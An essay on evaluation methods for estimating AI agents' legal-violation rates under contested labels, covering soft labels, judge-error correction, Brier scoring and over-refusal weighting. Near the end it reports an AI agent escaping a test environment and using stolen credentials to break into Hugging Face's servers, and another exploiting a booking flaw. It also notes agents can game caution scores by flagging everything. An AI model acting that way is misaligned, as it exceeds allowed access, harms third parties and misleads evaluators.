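| Each counts by its share of votes (soft labels) | 52 | 26% | The expected rate, if judges would divide as these lawyers did |
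| Those with at least three "unlawful" votes | 55 | 27.5% | The share that most of the panel calls unlawful |
| All | 70 | 35% | The highest rate that fits the clear labels |

The majority rule treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. The 27.5% it produces accurately describes the panel's majority votes, but it equals the true violation rate only if the majority is always right or its mistakes cancel out.

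The 26% is an average over possible outcomes, and how close it is likely to be to the true rate depends on how the contested actions are related. If courts would decide each one independently, the true rate would probably be between 23% and 29%. But if all 40 depend on whether a website's terms bind someone who isn't logged in, a single appeals ruling could settle them all the same way, and the rate would be either 15% or 35%. A tester should therefore report how many separate legal questions the contested actions raise.

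Adding an imaginary vote to each side would inflate the soft-label rate here from 26% to 33%, mostly by giving each of the 130 clearly lawful actions a one-in-seven chance of being unlawful. The correction is sensible for a single item labelled by a small panel, but the tester should leave it out for actions that a binding decision or a plain rule already settles.

Researchers normally report a range when the data don't determine one figure, as Fischman did for disagreement between judges. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, propose two kinds of range for tests of AI models. The tester can calculate the narrower one if they know which items have more than one reasonable answer, as in the example, and the wider one with only an estimate of how many such items there are. If the tester had the majority labels and knew that 40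 were doubtful, but not which 40, the violation rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 47.5%, a range twice as wide as when the contested items are known.

A forced choice between "lawful" and "unlawful" can hide uncertainty. Five lawyers might all think a question could go either way, lean slightly towards "unlawful", and produce a 5–0 vote. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. They compared five commercial AI models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual single-answer method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. Toxicity is vaguer than most legal rules, but marking every reasonable answer would take a legal panel very little extra time.

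### Sampling error

The rates above describe only the 200 actions in the test. Another 200 tasks would have produced a somewhat different mix, so a tester who wants to generalize also has to allow for sampling error.

The usual 95% interval around the majority figure of 27.5% runs from 21% to 34%. It covers only sampling error and is calculated as if every label were correct, so it excludes both ends of the legal range, 15% and 35%. Adding sampling error to each end of that range gives an interval of about 10% to 42%. With 2,000 actions in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 13% to 37%, but adding more actions could never make it narrower than the 20-point legal range.

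The two kinds of uncertainty need separate entries in a report because they have different remedies. More tasks reduce sampling error, while legal doubt needs more research, a better panel or a court ruling. (The intervals also assume 200 different tasks. Running ten scenarios 20 times each would provide much less information.)

### Correcting for a labeller's known mistakes

Suppose an AI model labels the 200 actions instead of the lawyers, and calls 55 of them unlawful. If the tester knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the total without finding the individual errors. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI models that grade other models.

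The formula needs two properties of the labeller. Sensitivity is the share of unlawful actions that it labels unlawful, and specificity is the share of lawful actions that it labels lawful. Its "unlawful" labels consist of the violations it catches and the lawful actions it wrongly flags:

labelled rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

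true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the corrected rate is (0.275 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 21.9%, or about 44 violations instead of 55. The result depends heavily on specificity: with sensitivity still at 0.9, the corrected rate would be 26.5% if specificity were 0.95 and 10.7% if it were 0.80. If the tester had estimated sensitivity from 50 unlawful actions and specificity from 50 lawful ones, and both estimates were 0.9, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 33%.

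False alarms matter most when violations are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out. If an agent breaks the law in 1% of its actions, a labeller that catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of lawful actions would report a rate of 2.9%. A labeller can also miss every violation. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the labelled rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, so it can't recover the missed cases.

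In law, the main obstacle is that measuring sensitivity and specificity requires items whose true status is known. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right answers or have already settled their disagreements. The legal items that meet this assumption are mostly the clear ones, and labellers usually make more errors on contested items. The correction then goes wrong because it assumes that the error rates measured on clear items apply to the whole test.

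The tester can still use the formula to estimate the rate a panel of lawyers would have reported for all 200 actions. The panel labels a random sample of the actions, and the tester measures how often the AI model's labels differ from the panel's majority. The estimate corrects for those differences, but not for any mistakes the lawyers make about the law.

### When two agents can still be ranked

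A second agent, B, attempts the same 200 tasks as the agent in the example, A. On 30 of the 40 tasks where A took a contested action, B takes the same action, and on the other 10 it does something clearly lawful. B also avoids 6 of A's 30 clear violations. B's violation rate is then between 12% and 27%, which overlaps with A's range of 15% to 35%.

B is still better, however the courts decide. The 30 contested actions that the agents share must get the same label for both, so they don't affect the difference between the agents' violation rates. A has 6 extra clear violations and could have up to 10 more from its extra contested actions, so its rate is between 3 and 8 percentage points higher. Even if all the contested actions are lawful, the agents differ on six tasks, and B does better on all six. If the agents were equally good, a result that one-sided would happen by chance only about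 3% of the time.

If the two agents had taken different contested actions, the uncertainty about those actions would not cancel out when their rates were compared. A's rate could be anywhere from 12 points below B's to 23 points above it, and the tester couldn't rank them without an assumption about the contested actions.

The tester can then calculate how strong an assumption the ranking needs. Suppose Agent C commits 36 clear violations and takes 10 contested actions. A has fewer clear violations, but C does better overall if the average chance that a contested action is unlawful is above p, where

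30 + 40p = 36 + 10p

That gives p = 0.2. The panel's average of 0.55 is well above that, so C ranks higher unless the panel is badly wrong. A tester who counted only clear violations would have ranked A first.

An AI labeller can also reverse a ranking by making more mistakes about one agent than another. Suppose a terse agent breaks the law in 20% of its tasks and a persuasive one in 25%. The labeller's specificity is 0.9 for both, but the persuasive agent's explanations reduce the labeller's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6. The labeller will flag 26% of the terse agent's tasks as unlawful and 22.5% of the persuasive agent's. Correcting both figures with the terse agent's error rates widens the gap, giving 20% for the terse agent and 15.6% for the persuasive one.

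Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. One AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same judge error rates for both models could make the less accurate model look better, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and the difference between the two.

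Very small gaps between scores mean little even without these problems. In October, Vals AI listed the top three models on LegalBench at 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. If those scores are simply the percentage of questions answered correctly, wrong labels on 0.13% of the questions could account for the whole gap between first and third place.

### Scoring a model's legal judgement

Some tests ask a model whether an action is lawful instead of letting it act. If the model answers with the probability of a violation, a tester can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each item, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if the court finds a violation, 0 if it doesn't) from the forecast and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

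Suppose 70% of the judges who might hear a case would find a violation. A model that forecasts f can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

The best forecast is therefore the honest one, 0.7, which scores 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a confident answer of 1. The 0.21 comes from the judges' disagreement, so greater legal skill can't reduce it. This means a model's raw Brier score is worse on a test with more contested items, even if the model is just as good.

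Few test items ever get a ruling, so a tester may have to compare forecasts with soft labels. If the model's forecast is f and the soft label is 0.7, the squared difference (f − 0.7)² leaves out the unavoidable error that comes from uncertainty about the ruling itself. But if the 0.7 comes from a panel, the score measures how closely the model matches the panel's opinion, not how well it predicts courts.

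Disagreement also limits accuracy, the share of answers that match the label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert taking a test in which the majority label counts as the correct answer. If 60% of experts choose the majority label on every item, another expert should score about 60%. On the 200 actions, a sixth lawyer drawn from a population with the same spread of views as the panel would match the majority on about 27 of the 40 contested actions. If that lawyer also matched the majority on all 160 clear actions, the score would be about 93.5%.

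A model can score above 93.5% by learning to predict what most lawyers say. But if the labels are rulings by randomly assigned judges who divide as the panel did, no model can beat 93.5% on average, because even the best forecaster can only name the more likely result in each case.

Contested items also make it hard to tell experts from novices. The sixth lawyer's score on the 40 contested actions could easily fall anywhere between 53% and 82%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Elangovan and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists were right 95% of the time where nearly all five agreed, but only 63% of the time where the five had split 3–2. At spotting medical devices, the radiologists beat two leading AI models by more than 22 points when the labels were nearly unanimous, but the models did slightly better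 when the labels were split. A single combined score could have hidden the models' weakness, so the researchers recommend separate scores for each level of agreement.

Another common check is calibration, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Xu and colleagues warn that the usual version compares the model only with the majority's answer. If lawyers split 3–2 on every item, a model that always picked the majority's answer with 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated, although two lawyers in five would reject each answer.

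### Dropping contested items

The simplest response is to drop the 40 contested actions and report 30 violations out of 160, or 18.75%. Nobody on the panel would dispute the remaining labels. It also seems unfair to call an agent a lawbreaker on a 3–2 vote. The website and stock-photograph tests similarly left out conditional terms and fair use.

Dropping contested actions from the score rewards agents for taking them. An agent that took a contested action in 190 tasks and a clearly lawful one in the other 10 would have a violation rate of zero. The method also gives each agent a different denominator, since each takes a different number of contested actions.

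Removing ambiguous items also removes the cases where people most need to know how an agent behaves. Most users know that breaking into a server with a stolen password is illegal, but they may well rely on an agent to notice that a website's terms are ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that removing every ambiguous item is generally not viable, because many people see questions about safety and harm as inherently subjective.

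Disagreement can also be informative. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared training models on the full spread of people's answers (soft labels) with training them on a single label. On three sets of images and text, soft labels brought the models' predictions 32% closer to the spread of human answers without reducing accuracy. The evidence in law is weaker, since soft labels hardly helped LegalBERT match the votes of European judges.

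A tester can keep contested actions in the results without claiming to know whether they are lawful by reporting three shares: 15% clearly unlawful, 20% contested and 65% clearly lawful. Developers get the undisputed figure they want, and if an agent improves its record by switching from clearly unlawful actions to contested ones, the contested share rises.

The contested actions can then have their own score, based on how the agent handles the legal uncertainty. The agent could go ahead without comment, flag the problem, ask somebody, find a clearly lawful alternative or decline. Asking the user helps most when a fact is missing, such as whether the website's owner has given permission. But a user can't settle what a contract means, and may be the person who wants to break it. For a question of law, the agent would do better to flag it for a lawyer or look for another source of the data.

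Declining has a cost. If the agent had refused all 40 contested actions, it would have avoided an expected 22 violations, but it would also have refused an expected 18 lawful actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a violation does harm V, an over-refusal does harm R, and the action has probability q of being unlawful. Declining is then better than going ahead if

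q × V > (1 − q) × R

If taking an unlawful action is as bad as declining a lawful one, the agent should decline when q, the probability that the action is unlawful, is above 0.5. If taking an unlawful action is four times as bad, the agent should decline when q is above 0.2. A tester who rewards caution should publish the weights given to the two mistakes, because changing them may reverse the ranking of agents that go ahead and agents that decline.

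An agent gives up less by flagging doubt than by declining, but doubt is easy to fake. The agent could attach "this may be unlawful" to everything it does and get full marks on the contested actions, so the tester also has to check the clearly lawful ones. Flagging 32 of the 40 contested actions and 6 of the 130 clearly lawful ones shows that an agent can tell them apart, which flagging all 170 would not. The benefits study found a similar problem when more elaborate prompts made AI platforms withhold decisions in clear cases.

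### Counting "felonies" before a court has ruled

Felony Bench, a website launched in 2026, counts incidents in which AI agents affected outside organizations, and calls them felonies. In August, its table listed eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI and one for Meta, though the text description of its chart listed seven for OpenAI. The site's tone is joking, but the incidents are serious. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes one in which an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

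The site counts one felony for each unique instance in which an agent affects a third party, and leaves out agents that only escape their test environment. This rule contains no legal test. An agent's use of a flaw in a gym's booking system to cancel other people's classes counts as one felony, as does the break-in at Hugging Face.

Calling an agent's action a felony means much more than saying it affected somebody. A felony is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, committed by someone the law can hold responsible, with whatever state of mind the offence requires. Under the CFAA, a first offence of obtaining information without authorization is often only a misdemeanour, unless the offender acted for profit, to further another crime or to get something worth more than $5,000.

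The conduct itself is the easier part to label. Above the Law, a legal news site, lists accessing a protected computer without authorization among the elements of a CFAA crime, and the break-in seems to fit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, thinks the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit such actions by a human. It adds that no individual operator directed the activity, and that Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a harmful system.

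Lawyers disagree about whether the company could be guilty. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said the department does have statutes that cover a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the CFAA's provision on reckless damage requires the access itself to be intentional. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue* that the incidents raise the question of whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when an autonomous AI agent does the hacking. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

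In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hacks (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This is a civil case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so a win for California would not be a felony conviction. The number of violations also depends heavily on what counts as one. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the complaint describes a July incident involving about 700 agents and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation. The total would be $1.75 million if each agent counted as one violation, but $12,500 if each of the five companies that Felony Bench lists for the Hugging Face incident did.

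A more careful entry for the break-in would separate the legal questions. The labels below are illustrations, because no panel has considered them:

| Question | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Would a person who knowingly did the same have broken the CFAA? | Mishcon de Reya thinks it likely | Probably or clearly unlawful |
| Did OpenAI commit a crime? | Former officials differ; the FBI had announced no investigation by late September | Contested |
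| Did OpenAI break California's civil law? | The state sued in November | No ruling yet; needs a forecast |

Lawyers are usually more cautious, even when a judge has ruled. The law firm Cooley called its account of Amazon's first victory over Perplexity *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). That caution was justified, because the appeals court cancelled the order five months later. Felony Bench could keep its table and counts by describing the incidents as conduct that would probably be illegal if a person did it knowingly, though each entry would need checking against that description.

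### What to report

A report on the 200 website actions could fit the essential information into one table:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | What a federal trial judge would decide if the website's owner sued, on the stated facts |
| Legal question | Breach of the user's contract with the owner; no other law assessed |
| Jurisdiction | California |
| Dates | Actions in November 2026; legal research up to 1 December 2026 |
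| Panel | Five contract lawyers, who read the same file and answered separately; no AI labels |
| Agreement | Pairs of lawyers agreed on 89.5% of labels overall and 47.5% on contested actions; Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Share contested | 40 of 200 actions (20%), raising three separate legal questions |
| Range | 15% to 35%; about 10% to 42% with sampling error |
| Sensitivity to the combining rule | 20% if four of the five lawyers must agree, 26% with soft labels, 27.5% with majority labels |
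| Handling of doubt | The agent flagged 32 of 40 contested actions and 6 of 130 clearly lawful ones |
| Over-refusal | Reported separately, from tasks that the agent declined |

If only one person labelled each action, the agreement entry should be "not measured", and the tester can't give a range until other lawyers have labelled at least a random sample of the actions. If the tester also publishes the individual answers, readers who prefer another rule for combining them can calculate their own rate, and anyone can update the labels when a court decides one of the three questions.
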